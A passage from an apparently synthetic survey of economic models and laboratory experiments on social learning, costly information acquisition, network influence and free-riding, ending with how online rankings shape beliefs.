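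The remaining remedy is to publish information about the biases. If the best group has k sources, k − 1 sufficiently precise reports will lead people to that group from any prior. In the phone example, one report on the expert's bias is enough. Liang and Mu compare this remedy to public funding for research on methods. But the funder has to know which group is best and how its biases are related, or else pay for reports on every bias.

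### Rankings, motives and misplaced trust

Liang and Mu's agents choose freely from a fixed list of sources. Online, search engines and feeds influence which sources people see first. How much a single diversion matters depends on the sources. In *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019), Liang, Mu and Vasilis Syrgkanis study a reader who needs all her sources to learn the answer. Suppose two independent unknowns matter equally to her, with variances of 6 and 1, and an hour of reading on either adds one unit of precision. She should spend the first 50 minutes on the more uncertain one and then divide her time equally. If a website diverts her to the other for the first hour, she can make up for it afterwards, and by 2 hours and 50 minutes in total she has read exactly what she would have read anyway.

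In the phone example, however, one push towards the check would change what everyone reads from then on. A platform could therefore easily free a crowd from a trap, but a platform that always lists the most immediately useful source first would keep the crowd trapped. Liang and Mu's agents also know which source each reading came from, whereas a platform may merge many sources into one score. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) studies this loss of information and finds an upper limit on how much knowing the source helps when people learn from many sources.

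The sources in both main models have no motives. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis also consider two news outlets that compete for a reader's time and slant their reports in opposite directions, each towards its own party. The reader has to follow both to cancel out the slants. In the long run, she spends more time on the noisier outlet because she needs more of its reports to learn the same amount. This gives outlets a reason to be imprecise, but the more accurate outlet gets all her attention at the start, so they also have a reason to be precise. The more slanted the outlets are, the shorter this initial period is and the less they gain from accuracy. In one numerical example that fits their formulas, doubling the slant that outlets prefer cuts what the reader learns per hour by more than three-quarters.

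Outlets without any political aim can also draw attention away from common questions. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) models profit-seeking outlets that divide their coverage of a proposed policy between an aspect that everyone values alike and aspects on which people disagree. The formulas imply that a monopolist covers only the common aspect, which appeals to every reader. As more outlets enter, each one serves a narrower audience and covers the divisive aspects more, until the two kinds of coverage have equal weight. Each reader is then better informed about what matters to her. But Perego and Yuksel show that in a large enough society every reader is worse off, because other people's votes increasingly reflect concerns she does not share. People neglect the common question here because the market supplies less information about it, whereas in Bobkova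 and Mass's model they neglect it because others have already studied it.

Liang and Mu also assume that people judge sources correctly given what they know. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, drop this assumption. Their agents learn how accurate a source is (how strongly it correlates with the truth) by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased.

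Suppose a woman knows that her own judgement has an accuracy of 0.2. An outlet that was always right would then have a correlation of 0.2 with her judgement. Suppose also that her judgement leans slightly towards her party, with a correlation of 0.1 with the party line, which is unrelated to the truth. An outlet that only repeats the party line will have a correlation of 0.1 with her judgement, so she will conclude that its accuracy is 0.5, when it is actually zero. The less accurate her own judgement is, the more a small lean distorts her trust.

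More sources do not necessarily correct this error. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be about as large among people who see a wide range of outlets as among those who see only outlets on their own side. In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2021) model people who learn partly from what friends pass on. They find that when people even slightly misperceive how selectively their friends share news, abundant first-hand information can drive their beliefs to opposite extremes.

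Misplaced trust also weakens the case for publishing information about biases. In Liang and Mu's model, people believe a report on the expert's bias and switch to the better sources. Someone who treats her own judgement as the standard may instead decide that the report is biased.

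## Gathering information in a network

In the models of Ali and of Liang and Mu, everyone can see what earlier people chose or read. But most people hear only from a few friends and colleagues, who have heard from theirs. Someone deciding how much to read before talking to them has to consider how much her reading will affect her final beliefs. That depends on who listens to whom.

### Large crowds with free signals

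Under the DeGroot rule, the consensus is a weighted average of everyone's starting opinion. Golub and Jackson assume that each starting opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. They also set a minimum variance for these errors, so a society can't reach the truth just because one member is almost perfectly informed. They call a society wise if the consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of people grows, and they prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

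If one person's influence stays at 1/5 however many others join, her error always adds 1/25 of its variance to the variance of the consensus. Suppose 99 people stand in a ring, and each gives equal weight to herself and to the person on either side. Everyone has an influence of 1/99, so if each opinion has a variance of 1, the consensus has a variance of 0.010. Now add a central person who listens equally to everybody. Each person in the ring gives her the same weight as each neighbour. By Kumar's formula, her influence is 100/496, or about 0.20. The variance of the consensus rises to 0.047, so the group is less accurate despite having one more signal. Her influence would still be 0.20 with a million people in the ring.

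If all links are mutual and people weight their contacts equally, influence is proportional to the number of contacts. The only obstacle to wisdom is then a person whose contacts remain a fixed share of all contacts as the network grows. In other networks, a small group can also prevent wisdom if everyone gives it at least some minimum of attention, directly or through others.

In this theory, whether a society is wise depends only on the network, because the quality of the signals is given. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, so no error can have a variance above ¼. But if people choose how much to read, those with little influence have little reason to read carefully, and in a large society with no dominant member, everyone has little influence.

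### Choosing accuracy before a conversation

Kumar's agents know that they will average their opinions until they agree, and each wants the consensus to be accurate. An agent chooses her signal's accuracy τ, which is one divided by its standard deviation, and pays k per unit. If her influence is π, her signal adds π²/τ² to the variance of the consensus, so she minimises

π²/τ² + kτ

A little more accuracy lowers the first term by 2π²/τ³ per unit. She stops when this equals k, which gives

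τ = (2π²/k)^(1/3)

Accuracy is therefore proportional to influence to the power 2/3, so an agent with twice the influence chooses a signal that is 59 per cent more accurate. Other agents' errors add to the variance separately, so their choices of signal do not affect hers.

In Kumar's example, four people give equal weight to everyone and k is 4, so each has an influence of 1/4 and chooses an accuracy of 0.315. A planner minimising the group's total loss would count the benefit of each signal to all four people and choose an accuracy 4^(1/3) times as high. Kumar rounds this factor to 1.6 and gets 0.504, but the exact answer is 0.5. With n people, the factor is n^(1/3) in every network, though it is exact only when the cost is linear.

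Kumar's formulas also imply how accurate the consensus is. With n people of equal influence, its variance is 1/(nτ²). Putting in the accuracy they choose gives

variance of the consensus = (k/2)^(2/3) × n^(1/3)

This grows with n, so larger groups are less accurate. The table shows the results for k = 4.

| People | Accuracy each person chooses | Variance of the consensus | Accuracy the planner chooses | Variance under the planner |
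|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 1.59 | 0.794 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.315 | 2.52 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.079 | 5.04 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

In the group of 32, each person has little influence, so she buys a signal with a variance of about 161. Averaging 32 such signals does not make up for their imprecision. Including the cost of information, each person loses 5.35, compared with 4.76 if she had researched the question without talking to anyone. Even the most influential person's influence shrinks to zero as the group grows, but the society is not wise, because the errors grow faster than averaging can remove them.

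Two of the assumptions behind this result are that the weights are fixed, so nobody can discount a neighbour who has hardly read anything, and that agents have no prior. If everyone's prior knowledge let them guess with a variance of 2, the members of the larger group would do better to ignore the conversation.

The third assumption is that a signal's cost is proportional to its accuracy in Kumar's sense, τ. If each reading is an independent draw, 100 readings make a signal ten times as accurate, so they cost only ten times as much as one. This favours one person doing a lot of research over many people each doing a little. If the cost were proportional to τ², so that every reading cost the same, the variance of the consensus would be √k for any number of people and any network. If the cost rose faster than τ², larger groups of equals would be more accurate.

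The cost function also determines whether concentrated influence makes the consensus less accurate. When the 99 people in the ring choose their accuracy with k = 4, the consensus has a variance of 7.34. Adding the central person lowers it to 6.87, although she made the group less accurate when signals were free. She has 25 times anyone else's influence, so she chooses a signal about 8.5 times as accurate as theirs. With the linear cost, the consensus is least accurate when everyone has equal influence.

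In an extended model, Kumar reaches the opposite conclusion. Accuracy is fixed, agents choose which aspect of the state to study, and those who study similar aspects give each other more weight. They choose aspects that make influence as equal as possible. Equal influence is best here because agents need no incentive to read.

### When neighbours buy similar information

Risco's agents mix a free signal with a more accurate paid one, then average the result once with their neighbours' opinions, using fixed weights. If x is the weight an agent gives the paid signal, θ is the state and b is her belief after the conversation, her payoff is

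−(θ − b)² − cx

where c is the cost of relying entirely on the paid signal. Let F be the variance of the free signal, V the smaller variance of the paid one, and α the covariance between different people's paid signals, which measures how far they share the same errors. Let w be the weight she gives her own opinion, and N the sum of her neighbours' purchases, each multiplied by the weight she gives that neighbour. Her best choice is

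x = (2F − c/w²)/(2(F + V)) − αN/(w(F + V))

or zero if this is negative. The first part is what she would buy if her neighbours bought nothing. The second part is the reduction caused by their purchases, and it disappears if α is zero.

Free-riding usually arises because a person who learns a lot from others gains less from learning more, as in the models of Burguet and Vives or Bobkova and Mass. Risco's agent gives her own opinion the weight w however well informed her neighbours are, so reducing her own independent error is always worth the same to her. She still buys less information when they buy more, because their paid signals share errors with hers, and shared errors do not average out. If all her colleagues have read the same newspaper, reading it too will add less to her final belief than it would if they had read nothing.

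Suppose three friends weight each other equally, with F = 3, V = 1, α = 0.8 and c = 0.1. Each would buy 0.64 if the others bought nothing, and in equilibrium each buys 0.46. Their combined payoff would be highest if each bought 0.51. Now suppose one friend becomes stubborn and gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8. In equilibrium she buys 0.71 and the others buy 0.41 each, while the combined payoff would be highest at 0.67 and 0.43. Moving from the equilibrium to these amounts would help the others but leave her worse off, since she hardly listens to them. Risco's printed equilibrium figures for both examples do not match the formula (the first has 0.23 instead of 0.46), but they lead to the same conclusions.

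Risco shows that the planner always wants agents to aim for more information than they do in equilibrium, but that some may still have to gather less, as the stubborn friend does. If people talk until they agree, the planner would have everyone gather at least as much as in equilibrium, though some may still be worse off.

With the same numbers and equal weights, nobody buys information in a group of eight or more, whereas the planner would want some purchases in groups of up to 59. The group still becomes more accurate as it grows, because everyone has a free signal and their errors are independent. With 100 people and no purchases, the variance of the consensus is 0.03. Kumar's large groups do badly because their members have no free signal.

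The two models also differ in whose reading matters. When Risco's agents talk only once, the number of people who listen to an agent doesn't affect how much information she buys, because she cares only about her own final belief. A person with thousands of followers may read little if she gives most weight to others' opinions. If the agents talk for a long time, her opinion comes back to her through other people, and the weight w in the formula becomes her influence. People nobody listens to then buy no information.

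### Who does the reading

When people react to each other's purchases, the network may not determine who buys information. Suppose a supervisor listens equally to herself and ten employees, and each employee gives her a weight of 6/7 and himself 1/7. F, V and α are as before, and c is 0.01. In one equilibrium, the supervisor buys 0.60 and the employees buy nothing. In another, each employee buys 0.69 and the supervisor buys nothing. The employees' expected squared error is 0.68 in the first and 2.22 in the second, because in the second they mostly listen to someone who has bought no information.

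Risco finds that there can be more than one equilibrium when a network is close to two-sided, meaning that people can be divided into two groups that each listen mainly to the other. If one side reads more, the other reads less, which gives the first side a reason to read more. Risco measures two-sidedness by the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the listening weights and the correlation between paid signals. If this eigenvalue is positive, there is only one equilibrium. In an example with three people, where two of them listen to the third but not to each other, adding even a weak link between those two leaves only one equilibrium.

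### Paying for links

In the models discussed so far, people can't choose whom they listen to. *The Law of the Few* (Galeotti and Goyal, 2010) lets them choose both their contacts and how much information to gather. Each unit of information a person gathers herself costs her c, and each link she forms costs her k. A link lets both people use what the other has gathered. Her benefit depends on the total information she can use, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

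In their example, the benefit of having y units of information in total is ln(1 + y), and the cost of gathering a unit, c, is ½. The value of one more unit is 1/(1 + y), which equals ½ when y is 1, so someone on her own gathers one unit. If she can use another person's information, she gathers only enough to bring her total up to one. Suppose a link costs 0.15. If linking to a person who gathers information is worthwhile for one person, it is worthwhile for everyone else, so all the information in the group is available to everyone. Total information is therefore one unit, regardless of the size of the group.

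Nobody would pay 0.15 to link to a person with less than 0.3 units of information, because gathering that much oneself is cheaper. In every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which anyone who changed her behaviour would be worse off, at most three people therefore gather information that others will pay to use. The rest of a large group gather nothing and link to them. If one person can gather information even slightly more cheaply than the others, she becomes the only hub, and everyone else links to her and gathers little or nothing.

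The hub gathers far less information than would be best for the group. With 100 people, the total payoff would be highest if she gathered 199 units instead of one. She also does worse than her followers, who get the same information for only the cost of a link. If a link costs 0.15, her payoff is 0.19 and each follower's is 0.54.

Galeotti and Goyal developed the model to explain surveys in which a minority informs everyone else. In a study of 4,000 people from the 1940s and 1950s, about 20 per cent were the main source of information for the rest. In a 1987 study of 1,400 consumers, the share was 25 per cent. Among 14,000 users of an online forum about the programming language Java, 55 per cent only asked questions and 13 per cent only answered them. In the surveys, the people who inform others also differ little from everyone else in observable ways, which fits the result about small cost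 differences. But the model predicts a fixed number of gatherers, so their share should approach zero in a large group. A share of 20 per cent is consistent with the model only if the surveys covered many small groups.

The model can also produce hubs who gather no information. If information passes along chains of links, one person may form links to several gatherers while everyone else connects to her. Someone with many followers may therefore not have done any research.

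### When central people read less

Myatt and Wallace (2019), in *Information Acquisition and Use by Networked Players*, reach the opposite conclusion about central players. Players in their model want their actions to match both the truth and what their neighbours do. They do not talk to each other, and each chooses how much attention to give to several sources. Some sources are more public than others, meaning that different players get more similar signals from them. Central players gather less information in total and rely more on public signals.

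Suppose a player puts half her weight on being right and half on matching others, and already knows what they will do. Learning the truth is then worth only a quarter as much to her as to someone who just wants to be right, because she will move her action only halfway towards what she learns, and moving it makes her match the others less closely.

The models give different results for central people because they define centrality differently. Kumar calls a person central if others' opinions depend on hers, which gives her a reason to read, while Myatt and Wallace call her central if her payoff depends on others' actions, which gives her a reason to watch them instead. An empirical study that only counts a person's links can't distinguish the two. In *Information acquisition and welfare in network games*, Leister (2020) finds that players' accuracies differ less than a planner would want,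 and proposes making people's investments in information public.

### Paying to see what others did

In sequential models, a link means seeing an earlier person's choice. In Song (2018), *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation*, each agent gets a free signal and then decides whether to pay a fixed cost to see some of the earlier choices. Agents pay only when their signal is weak, and otherwise act on it alone.

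Suppose signals are unbounded and an agent's own belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the example with densities 2s and 2 − 2s. Each agent can see only one earlier choice, and looking has a cost c of 0.1. In the long run, agents whose belief lies between 0.2 and 0.8 look and copy the person before them. The others follow their own belief and are right with a probability that ranges evenly from 0.8 to 1, or 0.9 on average. Everyone who copies is ultimately copying one of these people, so copiers are also right with probability 0.9. An agent with a belief of 0.8 gains 0.1 by looking, which equals the cost, so she is indifferent. In general, the probability of being right is 1 − c. Song gives 1 − 4c², which is 0.96 here, but that formula doesn't follow from the two equations that define the equilibrium.

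If agents who pay can see more and more earlier choices as the line grows, those who look eventually learn the truth. Agents with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9 then pay, and the overall probability of being right is 0.99. Song proves more generally that when some signals are strong enough that their owners would not pay even to learn the truth, late agents do as well as the cost allows if and only if the number of choices they can see grows without limit. Seeing one recent choice is enough for agents to eventually learn the truth when observation is free and signals are unbounded, but not when looking has a cost, because there is always some chance that the agent observed relied on her own signal and got it wrong.

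A cost of looking at others' choices can also improve learning. Suppose signals are bounded, so that an agent's own belief is equally likely to be anywhere between ¼ and ¾. If everyone sees all earlier choices at no cost, the public belief settles at ¾ or ¼, and late agents are right with probability 0.75. If looking costs 0.26, agents with beliefs above 0.74 or below 0.26 don't look. They make up only 4 per cent of agents, but their choices keep adding new evidence, so everyone who looks eventually learns the truth and the long-run probability of being right rises to 0.99.

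But the 96 per cent who look each bear a cost of 0.26, so the average payoff after costs is 0.74, slightly less than when looking was free. If the cost is time spent searching, the group therefore gains nothing overall, but if it is a fee, somebody receives the money and the better decisions are a real gain.

### People who start without an opinion

If only a few people gather information, most of a network starts with no opinion. The DeGroot rule works badly here because it needs a number from everyone. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) changes the rule so that people average only those neighbours who have an opinion. Someone without an opinion adopts the first one she hears, and someone whose neighbours have no opinions keeps her own. In the earlier example where only Cleo knew anything about the product, Ada and Ben would adopt her belief, and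 the consensus would be 0.9 instead of 0.557.

The new rule changes who has influence. Under the ordinary rule, a popular person has a lot of influence if links are mutual and people weight their contacts equally. Now an informed person's influence depends on how many people first hear about the subject through her.

Suppose ten people stand in a line, talk only to those beside them, and weight everyone they hear equally, including themselves. If only the two people at the ends have signals, each ends up with half the influence. If only the first and second people have signals, the second person's signal reaches everyone further along first. Her influence is about 0.89 and the first person's is about 0.11, although their signals are equally good. If each signal has a variance of 1, the consensus has a variance of 0.81 in this case, compared with 0.5 when the signals are at the ends.

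Banerjee and colleagues show that in some networks one informed person can have almost all the influence, even if nobody has many contacts. Golub and Jackson's condition would class such a network as wise, because it assumes everyone starts with a signal. To see how much this matters in practice, Banerjee and colleagues simulated the process on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages. When they placed the signals at random, the villages lost 21.6 per cent of the information on average, and a quarter of them lost about a third or more. When the signals started close together, the average loss rose to 35 per cent.

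The modeller still decides who starts with a signal here. If people chose whether to gather information, the clustered case might be common, since people who find a subject easy or interesting to research often know each other. But an informed person whose friends are also informed has less influence under this rule, so in a model like Kumar's she would have less reason to research the subject carefully.

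### Can people who average mechanically also be strategic?

Kumar's and Risco's agents seem to reason inconsistently. When they decide how much to read, they work out what everyone else will do and how opinions will spread. Kumar's agents also need to know their own influence, which depends on the whole network. Yet when agents in either model talk, they can't tell that they are hearing the same evidence twice.

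Risco replies that agents need not work anything out. People repeatedly face the decision of how much to read. Successful habits spread because others imitate them, and unsuccessful ones die out. In evolutionary models, this process can lead populations of unthinking players to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only her own behaviour.

This explains how simple people could come to read the right amount, but the same process should also teach them whom to listen to. In the equilibrium where the supervisor reads nothing, an employee who ignored her and relied on his own information would cut his expected squared error from 2.22 to 0.77 without gathering any more information. Risco argues that trust and past dealings fix the weights before a subject comes up. That is plausible for a single conversation, but the evolutionary argument needs many, which would give people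 plenty of chances to notice that the supervisor's opinions are poor.

People also learn slowly by trial and error in a large group. Each member of Kumar's group of 32 contributes only 1/32 of the variance of the consensus. If she read more carefully, she would hardly notice a difference in the consensus, and if everyone else simultaneously changed how much they read, she could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

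Risco's other defence is that a single round of averaging is rational if signals are independent and normally distributed and the weights match the signals' precision. But the right weights depend on how much each neighbour has read, which the agents choose. If a neighbour stopped reading, a Bayesian would give her less weight, and a neighbour who expected this would have to take it into account when deciding whether to stop.

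There is some evidence that real people adjust less than this. In the ball-grid experiment by Dasaratha and He, barely half of the participants expected better-paid peers to be more accurate, so fixed weights may describe fairly well how people listen. But the participants' own attention also responded to a peer's pay in the wrong direction, which weakens the idea that people have learned to respond correctly to their neighbours.

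## Laboratory tests of costly social learning

The models of copying and free-riding predict exactly who will pay for information. These predictions are hard to test outside the laboratory, because researchers don't know how accurate a review or a friend's opinion is. Experimenters avoid this problem with a task that Anderson and Holt introduced in 1997. Subjects take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter is drawing from. The urns hold coloured balls in different proportions, which everyone knows. In the original version, each subject sees one ball for free, as her private signal, and all the earlier guesses. She earns money if she guesses right.

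### When signals are free

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combines 13 experiments of this type, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. In situations where people did better on average by going against their own signal and following others, participants stuck to their signal in most cases. The average participant abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. People who overrate their own signals this much would presumably also pay too much for them.

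Part of the bias came from the method, however. Weizsäcker estimated the chance that a signal was wrong from the experimental data, including how often the balls had matched the urn. In small samples, that frequency can differ a lot from the true proportions, which the participants knew. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) calculated how players would behave if they judged all their information correctly and made only occasional mistakes. When copying others is the best choice, such players copy 88 per cent of the time, but Weizsäcker's method would put the figure at 61 per cent.

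Using the true proportions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants made the best choice in these situations 60 per cent of the time, not 44 per cent, and abandoned their signal at odds of about 1.6 to 1. They earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have earned. If the best choice is right 65 per cent of the time, tossing a coin earns 77 per cent of the maximum, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In a single experiment with almost 20,000 observations, the same researchers found hardly any bias.

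Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, add that the standard task allows mistakes in only one direction. After the first few turns, copying is nearly always right, so anyone who makes a mistake appears to trust her own signal too much. But Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, still find this bias, with people giving other people's information less weight than their own even after obtaining it.

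### Buying a signal

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged a small price for the private signal. Six subjects guessed in turn, and each saw the earlier guesses before deciding whether to buy. In equilibrium only the first player buys, as in the buying example with a price of 0.05, and everyone else copies her. Subjects bought too many signals, and the equilibrium predicted their behaviour poorly. Seeing a run of identical guesses did reduce their purchases, but by less than the theory predicts.

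Kübler and Weizsäcker explain this by estimating how many steps of reasoning subjects followed. The second player has to work out what the first did with her signal. The third has to work out what the second inferred from the first player's guess, and whether he bought a signal at all. Subjects followed only short chains of reasoning, and their inferences became noisier with each step.

Some of the extra buying may have been sensible, because real players make mistakes. Suppose signals are right with probability 2/3 and the first player guesses against hers 8.2 per cent of the time, the rate Duffy and colleagues observed in their experiment. Her guess is then right with probability 0.639. The second player is also right with probability 0.639 if he copies her, but 0.667 if he buys a signal and follows it. The signal is worth 2.7 per cent of the prize to him, whereas in equilibrium it is worth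 nothing.

That explanation does not apply to the timing experiment by Aycinena and colleagues, where participants had nobody to copy. A right guess earned 700 experimental dollars more than a wrong one, and in each period the computer drew the price of a ball at random between 0 and 100. Suppose again that a participant has seen three red balls and one blue and expects no more free draws. If she buys three balls, she will change her guess only if all three are blue. Buying them raises her chance of guessing right by 0.022, which is worth 15.5 experimental dollars. Buying five is worth 30.4, or about 6 per ball. She should therefore buy only if the price is below about 6, which happens in 6 per cent of periods.

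If she has instead seen two red balls and expects two more free draws, one extra ball is worth 15.5 to her, and she should buy in about 16 per cent of periods. When the same people faced both situations, they bought about 25 percentage points more often than the theory predicts in each, but the gap between the two situations was almost exactly as predicted, at about 9 percentage points.

Participants did not buy at random. The last ball in an even-numbered purchase can at most produce a tie, so it is never worth its price, and participants who bought chose an odd number 73 per cent of the time. Risk aversion does not explain the excess purchases either, since at the median level Aycinena and colleagues measured, it changes the value of a ball by less than 2 dollars. They mention fear of regret and curiosity as other possible reasons but could not test them.

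Some evidence supports curiosity as a motive for acquiring information. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) reports experiments in which subjects could pay for information before applying to schools. It measures curiosity by what a subject will pay when she has no chance of admission and the information is useless to her. Subjects searched too much at first, but the excess shrank over time, and in some later rounds they searched too little.

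At a constant price, someone buying signals one at a time should stop once the evidence favors one option by a fixed margin, however long that takes, as the first agent does in the models. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* finds that decisions instead become less accurate the longer subjects have been collecting evidence. A follower who assumed a fixed stopping rule would therefore place too much trust in a choice made after a long search. Subjects who had to decide in advance how much evidence to collect bought too much and were worse off than those who bought it step by step.

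In committees, where members vote and each member's signal benefits everyone, the evidence on free-riding is mixed. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) varied jury size and the price and accuracy of signals, and found that subjects bought more information than the theory predicts. Aycinena and colleagues cite two other voting experiments in which subjects bought less.

### Paying to see what others chose

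Çelen and Hyndman (2012), in *Social Learning Through Endogenous Information Acquisition*, reversed Kübler and Weizsäcker's arrangement by giving subjects free private signals and letting them pay for links that showed them their predecessors' decisions. The theory predicts that a small price for links makes subjects better off on average, for the same reason that a cost of looking can improve learning in Song's model.

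The results supported the prediction. Subjects also adjusted in the right direction when Çelen and Hyndman changed how informative the signals were. But they tended to conform and formed too many links, and unless the price was small, they would have been better off forming none. Excessive trust in one's own judgement could explain why Kübler and Weizsäcker's subjects bought too many private signals, but not why Çelen and Hyndman's subjects bought too many links.

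A small price for links improves learning only if the right people decline to pay it. *Selecting into social learning* (Nei and Vorjohann, 2026) tests whether they do. Each subject was randomly assigned one of two bags of marbles, received a private signal about which one it was, and guessed. She could then pay a posted price to revise her guess using a signal from other participants. Uninformed subjects refused information that would have helped them, while well-informed subjects followed the other participants.

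In Song's model, this is the harmful direction, because the crowd keeps learning only while well-informed people act on their own signals. Nei and Vorjohann attribute the problem to subjects not thinking about how others had behaved. Another online experiment, which included a non-human source of information, suggests that subjects ignore the context their peers' information came from.

### Choosing between a signal and other people's guesses

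When one kind of information is free and the other must be bought, it is hard to tell whether subjects prefer one kind or just like buying. Duffy and colleagues avoided this problem by making both kinds free and letting subjects have only one. Their 128 subjects, mostly Edinburgh students, guessed in groups of four. Each subject after the first could either draw a ball, which indicated the right answer with probability 2/3, or see all the earlier guesses. A right guess earned £5 if the experimenters picked that round for payment.

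In theory, the first three players should draw a ball and only the fourth should look at the earlier guesses. Two guesses are no better than one for the third player, because if she sides with the first player whenever the two disagree, she always makes the same guess as the first player. The fourth player can follow the majority of three independent signals, which is right with probability 0.741.

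| Place in line | Accuracy from earlier guesses, in theory | Accuracy given subjects' actual mistakes | Share who chose earlier guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.639 | 17.2% |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.639 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 0.741 | 0.662 | 83.6% |

Most subjects switched from a ball to the earlier guesses in third place, one place too soon. This made the guesses less useful to fourth players, who would have done very slightly better with a ball. Duffy and colleagues attribute the early switch to subjects overlooking that two guesses can cancel out, that a guess may itself be a copy, and that other people sometimes act against their own information. However, the expected loss was only about a penny, because choosing wrongly in third place lowered the chance of winning £5 by 2.7 percentage points and each round had a 1 in 12 chance of counting.

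Subjects also drew a ball more often when others would guess after them. Among those in second place, 82.8 per cent drew in groups of four, compared with 72.4 per cent in pairs, where nobody guessed after them. The payoffs are the same in pairs and groups of four, so a selfish player would make the same choice in either. Some subjects may have wanted to leave useful evidence for those behind them, a benefit that selfish people neglect in Banerjee's account of the herd externality. But Duffy and colleagues note that people may think differently in a larger group.

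In *Lone wolf or herd animal?* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), whether subjects should choose private or social information depends on how often the state changes. Subjects in groups of nine each received a signal of accuracy 0.7 and guessed the state. The state then either stayed the same or switched, and subjects chose between seeing a fresh signal and seeing everyone's earlier guesses. If the state stays the same with probability 0.9, following the earlier majority is right with probability 0.821, which is better than a fresh signal, but if it stays the same with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability only 0.58.

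About 63 per cent of subjects chose the better source more than three-quarters of the time. Another 19 per cent nearly always took the private signal, and 17 per cent nearly always looked at others. Copying too much and too little were therefore about equally common when the task allowed both. The two errors affect a crowd differently, though, because only people who rely on their private signals add evidence for those who come later in a sequence.

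Looking at others may also save effort. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, ran an experiment with 606 subjects who could not choose what to see. In two treatments, everyone in a group of eight saw all the group's signals, and in one of these they also saw the others' past guesses. The guesses contained no extra evidence, but subjects who saw them guessed better. They relied on them mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close and the majority was hard to see. Such guesses have no value in the standard models, because agents there count without difficulty. The experiment does not test whether people would pay for this help.

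### What urns leave out

These experiments are good at showing how purchases of information respond to a price, to others' visible choices and to the promise of later information, because the experimenter can change one of these and hold the rest constant. They are much less useful for studying how people choose between real sources, because every draw from an urn is equally reliable and the instructions state how often it is right.

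*Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition* reports a survey experiment in which people could buy one of several kinds of information to help them forecast national house prices. Participants valued their preferred signal and used it, but they disagreed about which one to buy, so making information cheaper did not bring their forecasts closer together. If all signals come from the same urn, that disagreement cannot arise, and cheaper signals should make beliefs more alike.

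People also don't usually pay for information with money. A subject sees the price of a ball before she buys it, but someone who opens a long article learns how long it takes by reading it. Lin and colleagues' ball-counting experiments do measure effort, but their subjects have nobody to copy. Dasaratha and He's subjects had a peer to copy and responded wrongly, which is one reason not to assume that the orderly response to money prices carries over to attention.

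### Does over-buying count against the models?

A model with endogenous information assumes that people adjust how much information they gather as circumstances change. A fully rational model also predicts the exact amount. Participants bought more than the rational model predicts, but most of the evidence on how they responded to changes supports the weaker assumption. They bought less when prices were higher and after runs of identical guesses, and the promise of free draws changed their purchases by about as much as predicted.

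Ordinary mistakes would also look like over-buying in these designs. Kübler and Weizsäcker's later players should never buy, and participants in the timing experiment should often buy only 6 per cent of the time, so almost any mistake is an unnecessary purchase. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* mentions evidence that subjects buy too much information when it is expensive and too little when it is cheap. Careless choices would produce both errors, whereas a general love of information would not lead subjects to buy too little.

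Over-buying does undermine the result that even the smallest price stops everyone after the first person from doing research. Suppose every agent in the buying example paid 0.05 for a signal, whether or not it could change her decision. The crowd would be right with probability 0.845, as it is when signals are free. Late agents would have an expected payoff of 0.795 after paying for the signal, compared with 0.70 when everyone copies the first agent. So at very low prices, the classic model with free signals may describe a crowd better than a rational model with costly ones. At higher prices this is less likely, because people buy less.

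The errors people make about each other are harder to fit into a rational model. Nei and Vorjohann's well-informed subjects paid attention to the crowd when they should have ignored it, and most of Duffy and colleagues' third players overrated two guesses. Adding random mistakes to a rational model would not produce a majority of wrong choices. A better model would let people respond to prices while misjudging how much others know, much as Kübler and Weizsäcker's estimates suggest. Information would still be endogenous in this model, but its predictions about crowds could differ from the rational model's. Practice might reduce these errors, but Duffy and colleagues' subjects kept making them even though they learned the right answer after each round. People who read about a subject online may never find out whether they were right.

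## How search engines and feeds shape starting beliefs

Urn experiments cannot show how people choose between real sources online, where they see much of their information without searching for it. People often call online information abundant, which can mean four different things, each of which changes a different part of a social learning model.

### Four kinds of abundance

Abundant information can mean a lower price per signal, which makes the crowd more accurate when agents in the buying example can buy as many signals as they like. It can mean more sources, which may help people find a better one but can also lead a crowd into a learning trap. Or it can mean that people see more of each other's opinions, which gives them more to copy and less reason to investigate.

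There is too much information online for anyone to look at all of it, so a ranking system chooses what people see. Suppose a product has two independent reviews, each right with probability 0.7, and a website displays only one. If the website picks at random, the review it displays is right with probability 0.7. If it instead displays a favourable review whenever there is one, the reader sees a favourable review with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when the product is good and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when it is bad.

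A reader who doesn't know this rule moves from a belief of 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3, as she would after any signal. If the product is bad, her average belief is 0.51 × 0.7 + 0.49 × 0.3, or 0.504, so reading has brought her no closer to the truth. After a random review, it would be 0.42. A reader who knows the rule would move only to 0.64 after a favourable review, but to 0.155 after an unfavourable one. Her average belief would be 0.403, slightly better than after a random review. The ranking therefore does harm only if readers don't allow for it.

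### Access without interest

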